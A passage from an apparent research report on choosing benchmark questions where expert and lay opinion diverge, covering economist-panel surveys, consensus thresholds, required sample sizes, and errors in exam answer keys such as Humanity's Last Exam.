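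Sometimes economists and the public were asked differently worded questions. The online appendix to Sapienza and Zingales's *Economic Experts vs. Average Americans* prints both versions of each question. On tax deductions for mortgage interest, the economists' version specified that cuts in tax rates would balance the budget and leave each income group's burden unchanged. The public heard only that "eliminating tax deductions on mortgages would lead to better financing decisions by individuals". The researchers themselves had removed the assumptions, and the resulting gap between the two groups was 54 points.

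Part of the 35-point gap isn't lay error, but the experiment doesn't show how much. People who hear the expert view and reject it may just be wrong and stubborn. The stock-price statement involves no government promise and no winners or losers, yet only 55 percent accepted it, and fewer did after hearing what experts thought. Ignorance or misconception seems the better explanation for that result.

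Language models are trained on text by people who reason like these respondents. If a label-free method marks the carbon-tax statement false, the result may reflect either a popular error or doubt that an actual government would run such a tax fairly. Scoring the second as a popular error would be a mistake. Test builders can put the assumption into the statement ("If the government returned all the revenue to households, ..."), but the economists would then have to vote on the new wording.

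### Rent control

Müller and Gsottbauer (2021), in *Why Do People Demand Rent Control?*, also tried telling people the expert view, with 4,034 participants in Germany. Some learned that most economists on the Chicago panel opposed rent control. Others learned one of two findings from San Francisco, either that rent control had reduced the supply of rental housing by 15 percent or that it had probably raised rents in the long run. A control group read about Brexit.

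Learning the economists' view lowered support by 0.56 points on a ten-point scale, from about 7. That was roughly twice the effect of learning either research finding. The drop is larger than the change in Sapienza and Zingales's survey might suggest, but in a follow-up three weeks later it remained only among people who had trusted the information.

The participants' beliefs about facts are more useful for test building. Before they received any information, they expected rent control to reduce the supply of housing by about 8.5 percent on average. On average, they were right about the direction of the effect but wrong about its size, and they supported the policy anyway. Their support depended more on whether they thought the policy was fair and expected to gain from it than on the information. The statement "Rent control reduces the supply of rental housing" therefore has an expert answer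 key, but the public may not disagree with experts about it. They may appear to disagree about "Rent control is a good policy," but no answer key exists for that statement.

### Identical wording for both groups

For *The People and the Experts*, Nordhaus and Rivers (2023) gave the same survey to 2,056 Americans and 36 of the 43 economists then on the panel. They chose simpler questions than those in the 2013 study, which had asked about topics such as the subsidies of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They scored answers from −1 for complete disagreement with the expert answer to +1 for complete agreement, with "don't know" as 0.

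On the claim that speculators drive large changes in oil prices, economists averaged 0.66 and the public 0.08. On free trade the averages were 0.62 and −0.04. Nordhaus and Rivers combined eight questions into an index of economic knowledge, deliberately leaving out any that involved values or divided the experts. They concluded that on these questions the public was mostly uninformed and not substantially wrong. (For a few, such as what happens to bond prices when interest rates rise, they estimated the expert answer instead of polling the panel.)

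If they are right, most of these gaps reflect ignorance, which makes them poor tests of resistance to popular error. But an average near zero can also come from two camps with opposite beliefs, and the public's answers were widely spread. The published averages don't show which explanation is correct.

Nordhaus and Rivers also gave a random half of the public respondents a reversed version of each statement. People should have reversed their answers too, but many tended to agree with whichever version they read. The statement that income differences mainly reflect skills and effort scored 0.05, while answers to its negation implied a score of −0.20 for the original. Economists were inconsistent in the opposite direction. Those who saw the original were about evenly split, at −0.11, while those who saw the negation rejected it, which implies a score of 0.44 for the original. The two groups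 had only 18 and 16 economists, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Internal coherence maximization labels both a statement and its opposite, so a test needs an expert answer key that holds for both. The oil question meets this requirement because the economists' answers to its two versions differed by only 0.06, but the income question does not.

Answer keys based on expert opinion also go out of date. In 2019, 42 percent of the panel agreed that robots and artificial intelligence would substantially increase unemployment, and 24 percent disagreed. In 2022, on a simplified version of the question, 16 percent agreed and 75 percent disagreed. When the Clark Center added ten members to the panel, it invited the original members to reconsider their past votes. Several did, but the center did not change the published charts.

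### A newer and smaller comparison

About a decade after the 2013 study, the Economics Observatory published a comparison of the US panel with 100 people recruited through Prolific, an online survey service, on ten recent statements. The average gap was 25 points, and it was no smaller for members of the public who said they knew a lot about economics. Nearly everyone in both groups who gave an opinion agreed that secure supplies of semiconductors should be a national objective, but only 41 percent of the public gave an opinion. The biggest difference was over a proposed ban on "price gouging", which means charging excessive prices during a market shock. Of those who gave an opinion, 80 percent of the public and 7 percent of the economists thought a ban would serve the US economy well.

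Those percentages leave out everyone who was uncertain. In the whole public sample, 32 percent supported the price-gouging ban, 8 percent opposed it and 60 percent took no side. Counted the same way, 33 percent of the public agreed that powerful companies were a significant cause of inflation ("greedflation") and 17 percent disagreed, while about 65 percent of the economists disagreed. The inflation claim is a promising divergent item, since members of the public with an opinion mostly hold the one that most economists reject. But 100 respondents are too few to establish that, and half of them had no opinion.

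### Language models on the panel's statements

In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) gave 15 language models 885 statements, dating from 2011 to January 2026, from the three panels and compared the models' answers with 45,983 votes by individual economists. They told each model in the prompt that it was an expert academic economist and asked it to choose one of the five positions. An answer counted as an exact match if it was the position most economists had chosen.

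The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, matched the panel's most common answer 64.6 percent of the time, and the worst, Grok 4.1, 45.2 percent. Individual economists matched their own panel's most common answer 52.4 percent of the time, less often than the better models. But exact matching is too strict a measure for models, because they almost never chose "strongly agree" (0.1 percent of answers, compared with 13.1 percent for economists). If most economists strongly agreed with a statement and a model only agreed, its answer did not count as a match. Up to 96.6 percent of a model's answers were within one step of the experts', but that measure is too generous, since it counts "uncertain" as close to "agree". Neither measure shows how often a model took the experts' side, which is what a true-or-false test requires.

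The models did slightly worse on newer statements, with average error rising by 0.007 points a year on the five-point scale, or about a tenth of a point over the whole period. This trend was significant only at the 10 percent level. Once Gürdal and Torul controlled for how much the economists disagreed and how many were uncertain, it shrank by about 74 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence is stronger that models do worse on contested statements, whatever their date.

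Some of the answers counted as mistakes may not be errors. If 40 percent of economists agree with a statement and the rest are spread over other positions, a model that disagrees is marked wrong, even though the evidence may not favour either side. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that on such questions their measure "conflates alignment with the dominant view and empirical correctness". Models also agree with one another far more than economists do. On the most contested third of the statements, two models gave the same answer 61 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for two economists. A test builder therefore can't treat agreement among models as a sign that a question has an answer key.

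The study also doesn't measure label-free elicitation. Its prompt specified whose opinion to give, and it didn't compare the models' answers with the public's. The panel's results are also online, so models may have memorised some of them. The error of one older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, jumped by 0.21 points on polls published after its training data ended, though Claude 3 Haiku's did not jump in this way.

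### Which statements can serve as test items

A panel statement is suitable for this test only if evidence could settle the answer and the economists largely agree on it. The table applies these two criteria to some of the statements above and to one that Nordhaus and Rivers added.

| Statement | Kind of claim | Test item? |
|---|---|---|
| Large changes in oil prices are mainly due to speculators | Cause of past events | Yes, though the public is divided |
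| Companies' market power was a significant cause of inflation | Cause of past events | Yes, after a larger public survey |
| "Buy American" rules significantly raise manufacturing employment | Effect of a policy | Perhaps, since 31 percent of economists were unsure |
| A carbon tax cuts CO2 more cheaply than car standards | Effect under assumed conditions | Only with the conditions stated |
| Artificial intelligence will substantially raise economic growth | Forecast | Not until the outcome is known |
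| The benefits of the stimulus exceed its costs | Weighing of gains and losses | No |
| The US should spend at least as much on slowing climate change as on defence | Policy preference | No |

The word "should" makes a preference easy to spot, but a statement can express one without it. The claim that banning price gouging would "serve the US economy well" combines a prediction about shortages with a judgment about who ought to bear them. A test builder could replace it with the claim that a price cap during a shock makes shortages worse, then poll economists and the public again.

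Recent panel statements are less likely to be in a model's training data, but many of them are forecasts. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* includes one from late 2026 on whether a proposed government charge of up to $70,000 per student would substantially reduce the number of international graduates working in the US. Another statement combines two claims, that applying Social Security payroll taxes to all earnings would improve the programme's finances and that it would make the programme more progressive. A single true-or-false label can't record a different answer to each. Since September 2022, the panel has used "substantial" to mean large enough to make a difference that matters for the behaviour involved, and a lay survey would have to include that definition.

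Older statements can be better material. One from an earlier version of the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* is that rising productivity in manufacturing makes labour-intensive services such as education more expensive, because workers can move between the two. It describes a mechanism and involves no value judgment. But most people have probably never thought about it, so it would test specialised knowledge better than resistance to popular error. The Clark Center also lets visitors run up to three archived polls at a time with a group of their own. Researchers could use this to collect lay answers to the economists' exact wording, which Sapienza and Zingales didn't have.

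## How large the gap between lay people and experts must be

Three questions that Sapienza and Zingales put to economists and American households show why keeping the statements with a large lay–expert gap fails as a selection rule. Each cell gives the percentages who agreed, were unsure and disagreed, counting everyone outside the first two groups as disagreeing.

| Statement, shortened | Economists | Public | Gap in agreement |
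|---|---|---|---|
| The benefits of the 2008 bank bailouts outweighed the costs | 70 / 15 / 15 | 39 / 12 / 49 | 31 |
| Raising the top income tax rate by one point would increase revenue | 97 / 3 / 0 | 66 / 8 / 26 | 31 |
| Large banks would be much smaller without implicit government support | 33 / 56 / 10 | 65 / 12 / 23 | 32 |

The gaps are almost identical, but only the bailout statement is a divergent item. A method that copied the public would get the tax statement right. Most of the economists were unsure about the size of banks, so that statement has no expert key.

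"The gap" can therefore mean the difference in percentage points, a difference in the most common answer, or the firmness of expert agreement. Only a very large difference in points guarantees that the most common answer differs. If a question has two answers and nobody is unsure, a gap above 50 points means that less than half of the public chose the experts' answer, because at most 100 percent of experts can have chosen it. With a smaller gap, the public majority may be on either side. With four options, even a 70-point gap doesn't guarantee a different most common answer, as the enzyme question showed.

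Exam designers have a similar measure, the discrimination index, which is the share of strong students who get a question right minus the share of weak students who do. A Florida State University guide rates 0.3 as good and 0.6 as very good. *Criterion-Referenced Language Testing* (2002) describes an even more similar measure, the difference index, which compares people who have mastered a subject with people who haven't. A cut-off of 0.3 would keep 13 of the 19 economics questions. Of those, the public's most common answer differs from the economists' on only five, and the economists have no majority view on two others. The cut-off suits exams because a question can separate strong students from weak ones even if the weak ones don't share a wrong answer.

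### Filtering the nineteen questions

A better filter first checks how much the experts agree. Requiring at least 80 percent of the economists to be on one side leaves nine of the 19 questions.

| Statement, shortened | Economists' answer | Public agreeing | Public disagreeing | Divergent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very few investors can predict a stock's daily moves | Agree, 100 | 55 | 29 | No |
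| Raising the top tax rate by one point would increase revenue | Agree, 97 | 66 | 26 | No |
| NAFTA made US citizens better off on average | Agree, 95 | 46 | 38 | No |
| A carbon or gasoline tax cuts CO2 more cheaply than car standards | Agree, 93 | 23 | 64 | Yes |
| Market factors explain most changes in gasoline prices | Agree, 92 | 54 | 37 | No |
| The 2009 stimulus lowered unemployment | Agree, 92 | 46 | 41 | No, narrowly |
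| Ending mortgage tax deductions would improve financing decisions | Agree, 89 | 36 | 49 | Yes |
| Bailing out carmakers lowered unemployment | Agree, 85 | 55 | 32 | No |
| The US can afford Medicare and Medicaid without cuts or taxes on incomes below $250,000 | Disagree, 85 | 68 | 22 | Yes |

Only three of the nine items are divergent. A labeller that always copied the public's most common answer would get the other six right, which could be mistaken for partial success. Tossing a coin would give a score of six or more about a quarter of the time. Scoring the three divergent items separately helps identify a labeller that copies the public, because it would get all three wrong. The other six are still useful as controls, for example to work out which side of a probe means "true".

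The analysis covers about 800 survey respondents per question, so one answer's lead over the other has a margin of error of six or seven points. On the stimulus, "agree" leads by only 4.3 points, which could be due to chance. If "disagree" is actually ahead, there are four divergent items and the copier scores five out of nine. The lead on NAFTA is 7.7 points, barely outside the margin, which is probably too narrow for a telephone survey because it assumes a simple random sample. The other seven leads are at least 13 points.

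The economists' percentages come from far fewer people. The 85 percent who rejected the Medicare statement were 28 of 33, and the 85 percent on the carmakers was also 28 of 33. If two economists had voted differently on either question, it would have fallen below the 80 percent threshold.

Each of the three divergent items was worded differently for the two groups. The public's mortgage question left out the assumptions in the economists' version, and the appendix by Sapienza and Zingales shows a mismatch on Medicare too. The economists judged whether "long run fiscal sustainability" required cuts or taxes, while the public heard that "the US economy can be made sustainable" without them. Someone could accept the public's version without having any view about the government's budget. The two carbon-tax wordings are closer to each other.

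### How firmly the experts must agree

The 80 percent mark is a convention. Medical researchers often use *Delphi studies*, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions several times and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 of them. The usual cut-offs for consensus were 70, 75 or 80 percent, with a median of 75 and a range from 40 to 100. *1st Global Consensus for Clinical Guidelines*, a survey of specialists in dental implants, defined "consensus" as agreement above 75 percent and "strong consensus" as agreement above 95 percent.

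Applying different cut-offs to the 19 economics questions gives the following results.

| Share of economists required on one side | Questions left | Divergent items | Score from copying the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 percent | 15 | 5, and one near-tie | 9 or 10 of 15 |
| 70, 75 or 80 percent | 9 | 3 | 6 of 9 |
| 90 percent | 6 | 1 | 5 of 6 |
| 95 percent | 2 | 0 | 2 of 2 |

The three most common Delphi cut-offs all select the same nine questions, because no question falls between 70 and 84 percent. Stricter cut-offs raise the score from copying the public. At 95 percent that score is perfect, so the remaining questions don't test resistance to popular error. This pattern depends on a handful of questions and may not hold in other subjects.

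How unsure experts are counted matters more than whether the threshold is 70 or 80 percent. Leaving unsure economists out of the total raises the number of questions that pass the 80 percent mark from nine to 15 of the 19. One of the six added is the claim that chief executives are paid more than they add to their firms. Among economists who took a side, 81 percent agreed, but more than half of the panel took no side.

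The newer comparison by the Economics Observatory is even more sensitive to which economists are counted. Among economists with an opinion, six of the ten statements pass the 80 percent mark, and two of the six (price gouging and "greedflation") are divergent items. When agreement is measured as a share of the whole panel, including members who didn't reply, none passes. The highest is the statement on semiconductors, at 76 percent, and the public agrees with it. Leaving out nonrespondents seems fair, since they may just have been busy. Economists who answer "uncertain" have given a view about the evidence, so the total should include them.

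### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a method scores 60 percent on two-option divergent items, where guessing would score 50. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to tell the two apart:

$$N = \left(\frac{a\,s_0 + b\,s_1}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

Here p₀ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.6. The standard deviation of the score on a single question is s₀ = √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 for a guesser and s₁ = √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49 for the method. The usual 5 percent significance level, which is the chance of mistaking guesswork for skill, gives a = 1.96. The usual 80 percent power, which is the chance of detecting skill if it is there, gives b = 0.84. The top of the fraction is then 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 194 questions, or 204 with a small correction that NIST also describes. Detecting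 55 percent accuracy would take 783 questions, and detecting 70 percent would take 47.

Three divergent items are too few to meet this standard, because coin flips would get all three right one time in eight. At least six are necessary, and with only six the method would have to get every one right. For sets this small, researchers should calculate the exact probability of each possible score, because the usual formulas rely on an approximation that works only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using that approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

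If three in 19 economics statements are divergent, finding 194 would mean screening about 1,230. Gürdal and Torul's collection from all three Chicago panels has 885, which would yield about 140. The true yield could easily be half or double that, since the estimate rests on only 19 questions, but economist panels alone may not supply enough divergent statements for the test.

Comparing two methods can take even more questions. A worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference between two models, even though both answer the same questions. Miller suggests that new test sets contain at least 1,000.

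### Questions that come in groups

All these numbers are for independent questions. Questions about the same topic partly repeat each other, because a model that knows one answer probably knows the other. On three test sets, Miller compared the ordinary standard error with one that allows for grouped questions. The number of questions needed grows with the square of the ratio of the second error to the first, so these ratios show how each kind of grouping would change the requirement of 194.

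| Test set | Grouping | Ratio of standard errors | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | About three questions per reading passage | 1.10 | 235 |
| MGSM | Each maths problem in ten languages | 1.88 | 686 |
| DROP | About 16 questions per reading passage | 3.05 | 1,805 |

*Confirmation bias* has 48 questions, 12 from each of four fields. If the scores on any two questions from the same field had a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of questions would be 48/(1 + 11 × 0.1), or about 23, and the standard error would rise from six points to nine. The 0.1 is an illustration, and four fields are too few to estimate the real correlation. Twelve fields with four questions each would be a better design for the same amount of work.

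Label-free methods also make answers to different questions depend on one another. Internal coherence maximization tends to keep giving whichever kind of answer it gives first, popular or expert. In the extreme case, a single run on 194 unrelated questions yields only one independent observation, which is whether the method chose the lay answers or the expert ones. The probes that split over Alice's opinion were similarly sensitive to their random starting values. Researchers should therefore repeat the whole procedure with different random starts and different subsets of questions, and report how much the scores vary between runs.

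### Strict and loose thresholds

Requiring a smaller gap provides more questions, but some of them will have no real answer. Suppose these make up a share w of the set and any method scores 50 percent on them. A method that gets 60 percent of the others right then scores 50 + 10(1 − w) percent overall. The number of questions needed to distinguish a score from chance is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its distance from 50, so a set of n questions has about as much statistical power as n(1 − w)² questions with real answers.

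Lowering the economists' threshold from 80 percent to a bare majority adds two clear divergent items, on the bank bailouts and on "Buy American" rules, for a total of five. If both have real answers, the set is equivalent to five good questions. If only one does, it is equivalent to 5 × 0.8² = 3.2, hardly more than the original three, and if neither does, 1.8. The bailout question asks people to weigh benefits against costs, which evidence alone can't settle, so lowering the threshold gains very little here.

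Questions without answers can also affect the labels a label-free method gives the others, because it learns from the whole unlabelled set. Canavan and colleagues tested label-free methods on a mixture of solutions to school maths problems and political value statements, such as typical liberal or conservative claims. An ideal method would be confident about the maths and give the political claims intermediate scores. None of the methods did this reliably.

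Strict thresholds have the opposite drawback, since the few questions that remain may be unrepresentative. They may be especially politically charged, which would be a serious problem because political leaning can stand out more than accuracy. The economics questions give mixed evidence on this. Sapienza and Zingales found that gaps were about 27 points smaller on highly partisan questions than on others, after allowing for how unsure the economists were. This is probably because a party dispute splits the public roughly in half, which leaves many people on the experts' side. The carbon tax question had the largest gap, and it counted as neutral because neither party had adopted the tax. Still, all three divergent items are about taxes or public benefits, and a method could sort such statements by ideology. Test builders can guard against this by including some questions where the expert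 answer suits the left and others where it suits the right.

There is no agreed threshold for how far lay people and experts must differ. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting expert consensus, says that there is no gold standard for defining consensus and that the appropriate level depends on the consequences of being wrong. For tests of label-free elicitation, a reasonable starting point is to require that 80 percent of the experts who reply agree on an answer, with unsure replies counted in the total. The minimum should be 70 percent, rising to 90 percent where questions are plentiful. Among lay people, the popular wrong answer should lead the expert answer by at least ten percentage points in a survey of about 1,000 people, which is well above sampling error.

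With these two rules, the test needs no separate rule about the size of the gap. On a two-option question where nobody is unsure, if the wrong answer leads by at least ten points, at most 45 percent of the public agrees with the experts. The gap must be at least 25 points if 70 percent of experts agree, 35 points if 80 percent do, and 45 points if 90 percent do. Test builders should fix the rules before they see any method's results, since moving the cut-off from 80 to 95 percent would have raised the copier's score on the economics questions from 67 to 100 percent. Only 36 percent of the Delphi studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed reported defining consensus in advance.

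## When the expert answer is wrong

A question can meet every threshold for expert agreement and still have a wrong answer in its key, because a large majority of experts can be mistaken. The key can also be wrong because the question writer made an error that nobody caught. Audits of AI exams show how common such errors are, and clinical trials give some idea of how often a whole profession is wrong.

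### Errors in exam keys

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used human reviewers and its own software to compare the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam with published research. About 29 percent were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson. Laboratories have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and chemists predict that the element would be a solid rather than a gas.

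The exam's organisers report lower figures in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They had students from leading American universities solve 200 questions in full, then discussed each objection with the students and the question writers until everyone agreed. After repairing or removing similar questions, they repeated the audit on 200 new ones and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the exam. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is about five points either way.

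For biology, chemistry and health questions, a separate review by several experts found a rate of about 18 percent. Counting every question to which at least one reviewer objected would have raised it to 25 percent, close to FutureHouse's figure. The organisers argue against this because in several cases one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that supported the answer key. Some questions also come from the contributors' own experiments, which makes the answers hard to check against the literature.

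The organisers' selection method probably raised the error rate. They didn't expect reviewers to verify every solution in full, and they accepted only questions that models got wrong. A model that gives the true answer to a question with a false key is marked wrong, so this filter lets most faulty questions through. To use an invented figure, if 3 percent of the 70,000 attempts (2,100) had a false key and all of those passed, they would make up 16 percent of the 13,000 that got through.

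*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 public questions. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged and repaired 1,143, but could not settle the other 689. Many of the repairs affected only the written solution or the notation, so not all 1,143 had a wrong answer key. One question concerned a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. Its key gave the reticular formation as the site of the damage, and the reviewers corrected this to the midbrain.

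GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14 to 52 percent on the questions whose wording or answer changed, and from 33 to 43 percent on the full set. The reviewers saw models' answers as part of their evidence, which may account for some of the improvement.

Among the questions that did not pass unchanged, specialists judged 38 percent of the biology and medicine answers to be plainly wrong. In the humanities and social sciences, they couldn't decide about roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers. The public has opinions on many social questions, so the subjects most likely to supply questions on which experts and the public disagree may also be the hardest to audit.

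Easier exams seem to have fewer errors. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an error rate of about 6.7 percent for MMLU, with the errors concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics.

### Medical practices that failed their trials

A second specialist can catch one specialist's slip, but not a mistake that all specialists make. Medicine provides evidence about shared mistakes because researchers sometimes run randomised trials of treatments that doctors already use. When a trial finds that an established treatment is no better than an older or lesser one, the result is called a *medical reversal*.

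*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading medical journal. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered up to 15 years, and *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covered cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

| Review | Studies of established practices | Reversals | Share |
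|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | 495 | 64 | 13% |

National guidelines once recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a later trial of about 2,500 patients, 10 percent of those with stockings developed clots, as did 10.5 percent of those without. Side effects occurred in 5 percent of the patients with stockings and 1 percent of the others. Before this trial, a test builder could easily have taken "Compression stockings prevent clots after a stroke" from the guidelines and labelled it true.

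These rates don't apply to expert opinion in general, because researchers have most reason to test treatments they doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. A single trial can also be misleading. Herrera-Perez and colleagues dropped 19 apparent reversals that systematic reviews contradicted, but for about half of the remaining 396, the reviews were inconclusive or didn't exist.

Many of the practices also had weak support to begin with. *The reversal of cardiology practices* reports that only 11 percent of the guidelines from two American heart associations rested on the best grade of evidence, and 48 percent on the lowest. A consensus among physiologists that blood is always red is much more likely to be right than a consensus among doctors about a treatment nobody has tested. Test builders should therefore record the evidence behind an expert answer as well as the percentage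 of experts who gave it.

### When agreement is evidence

Philosophers have asked when a person who can't judge a claim directly should believe it because experts agree. Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that agreement is good evidence when the best explanation for it is that the experts know the answer. Experts might also agree because of luck, a shared bias, or a decision to present a united front.

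Miller's example of a united front is a 1956 report on radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists who drafted it disagreed about which doses were safe, but they hid the disagreement. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject as their own, and thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

Miller considers knowledge the best explanation if a consensus meets three conditions:

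- The experts use the same terms and standards of evidence, so that they are agreeing about the same thing.
- Several different lines of evidence seem to support the answer.
- The experts are socially diverse, for example in their politics and sources of funding.

To argue for diversity, he imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Studies of patients, animals and cells might all support this conclusion, but if tobacco companies had paid for every study, it could still easily be false.

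Condorcet's jury theorem explains why independence matters. If each of 41 economists has a 60 percent chance of being right and they reach their views separately, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. If they all took their view from one textbook, the majority would be right only as often as the textbook.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, makes a similar point about choosing between experts who disagree. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, counting them adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but disputes the general principle. The principle does seem too strong, since a doctor who follows a colleague's advice only after checking that colleague's record adds some evidence. Agreement among experts who influence one another is therefore still evidence, though weaker than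 their number suggests.

Naomi Oreskes, in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, relies more on the quality of the theory, asking whether it has made successful predictions and survived attempts to refute it, among other tests. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller objects that the consensus then adds no credibility, because a theory that passed these tests would be just as credible if only a minority of scientists accepted it. The objection seems right, but it matters less to a test builder who can consult a specialist about the evidence. Without a specialist, the builder has to rely on social signs such as independence and diversity.

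The three main sources of expert keys have different weaknesses by these standards.

| Source | Independent judgement | Variety of evidence | Shared pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew's survey of AAAS members on GM food | Members answered separately, but most work in other fields and may rely on the same reports | The poll doesn't show it, but formal assessments do | Members may feel a duty to defend science |
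| Exam key | One writer, and reviewers who may see the intended answer | Often a single worked solution | Prizes for questions that defeat models may encourage trick questions |
| Chicago economist panel | Members vote separately, but all work at a few elite departments | Good where there are many studies, poor for forecasts | Members vote under their own names |

The expert answer on GM food safety is the best supported, because the formal assessments combined evidence that the poll couldn't. An exam key rests on agreement among very few people, but other specialists can check a written solution step by step. The economists include both Democrats and Republicans, which makes a shared political bias less likely, though they may still share assumptions that most economists learn in graduate school.

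Because "safe" is vague, scientists can also seem to agree about GM food when they don't. A narrow statement therefore meets Miller's condition about shared terms more easily than a broad one.

### What a false key does to the score

Suppose a share e of the keys in a set of two-option questions are false, and a method gives the true answer to a share a of the questions. The method matches the key when both are right, which happens on a(1 − e) of the questions if the errors are independent. It also matches when both are wrong, because a two-option question has only one wrong answer. The measured score s is therefore:

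$$s = a(1 - e) + (1 - a)e$$

If 10 percent of the keys are false and the method is right 95 percent of the time, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. A perfect method would score 0.90. Researchers who know the error rate can recover the true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{s - e}{1 - 2e}$$

The correction is sensitive to e. With the same score of 0.86, an error rate of 5 percent implies a true accuracy of 90 percent, while an error rate of 15 percent implies an impossible 101 percent.

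False keys also make small effects harder to detect. If a method is right 60 percent of the time and 10 percent of the keys are false, it will score 58 percent. Distinguishing that from guessing takes 304 questions, compared with 194 for a score of 60 percent.

The formula assumes that the method and the experts make unrelated mistakes. That is reasonable for a typing error in the key, but not for a mistake that experts have repeated in textbooks, because the model was probably trained on those textbooks. If ten of 100 divergent two-option items have a false key, the lay answer must be true on those ten.

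| Method | Answers that match the key | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the experts | 100 | 90 |
| Always finds the truth | 90 | 100 |
| Copies the public | 0 | 10 |

The test ranks a method that imitates experts above one that always answers correctly. Researchers want label-free elicitation for cases where a model knows better than experts, and this test would penalise a model for being right in those cases. If somebody later corrected the ten wrong answer keys, a method that copies the public would gain ten points with no change to its answers.

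A method that copies the public can also gain from errors in the answer key straight away if the set includes control questions on which the public and the experts agree. If both groups are wrong about five of 100 controls, copying the public scores 100 against the key, while a method that always finds the truth scores 95.

When a question has more than two options, the expert answer and the public's answer may both be wrong. A model that rejected both would still be marked wrong, because the expert answer is scored as correct.

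Errors in the answer key can also distort the supervised ceiling. A model that receives golden labels may learn the experts' systematic mistakes and get credit for repeating them. A label-free method that gave the true answers would then appear to fall short of the ceiling.

### Second panels

The most obvious remedy is to ask more experts without showing them the key. For *UrduMMLU* (2026), a set of exam questions in Urdu, two people familiar with the subject answered each question that came without a key. The team removed questions that either person had flagged or was unsure about. The two disagreed on 1,611 of the remaining 16,070 questions, or 10 percent, and the team kept only those on which they agreed.

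If two people made independent mistakes on four-option questions, a 10 percent disagreement rate would mean that each was wrong about 5 percent of the time. They would choose the same wrong option on only about one question in a thousand, so about 14 of the 14,459 agreed answers would be wrong. But if both had learned the same mistake at school, they would agree on it, and it would not show up in the disagreement rate. Checking the answers with a second panel is circular when its members learned from the same sources as the first.

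Panel members should answer separately before any discussion. Some philosophers, including Miriam Solomon, argue that discussion can push a group towards extremes and that combining independently formed opinions is better. Agreement reached over the rounds of a Delphi study is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who never saw each other's answers.

Reviewers also introduce errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compares its corrections to 100 MMLU mathematics questions with another team's corrections to the same questions. The two sets differed on one question, where an expert on the other team had accidentally replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

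### Questions on which models reject the key

A remedy that takes less work is to review the questions on which strong models reject the key, as SuperGPQA's developers did. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this with 73 multiple-choice statistics questions, checking the original exam whenever at most one model matched the key. It found two wrong answer keys. The other questions with very low scores were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question.

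Using models' outputs to choose which questions to recheck finds some errors efficiently but misses others. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several warning signs based on models' probabilities on 373 MMLU questions, nine of which expert reviewers had already found to be flawed. Each warning sign caught between two and four of the nine. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrects questions about long documents that one system had answered confidently but got wrong. The paper acknowledges that the error rate in the whole set is unknown because no random sample was checked.

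The method becomes circular when a model also decides who is right. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) used a GPT model's answers to estimate how many answer keys were correct among MMLU questions that two models had failed. If all three models had learned the same false answer, the GPT model would have rejected a correct key. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) warns of a similar problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Judging its labels by whether models agree could entrench the models' own biases.

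Using models' disagreement with the answer key to find errors in the key is circular. This would be especially harmful on questions where experts and the public disagree, because models may unanimously reject a correct answer if they all learned the same popular myth. Dropping those questions would make the set easier and the methods look better. Nobody would review the questions on which models repeat the experts' mistakes, because the models' answers would match the key.

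Zhai and colleagues avoided part of this problem by treating models' answers only as a reason to recheck a question. Test builders could go further by hiding the models' answers from reviewers and mixing in a random sample of questions that the models got right. They should also choose questions for review using different models from the ones they intend to test.

### Dated keys

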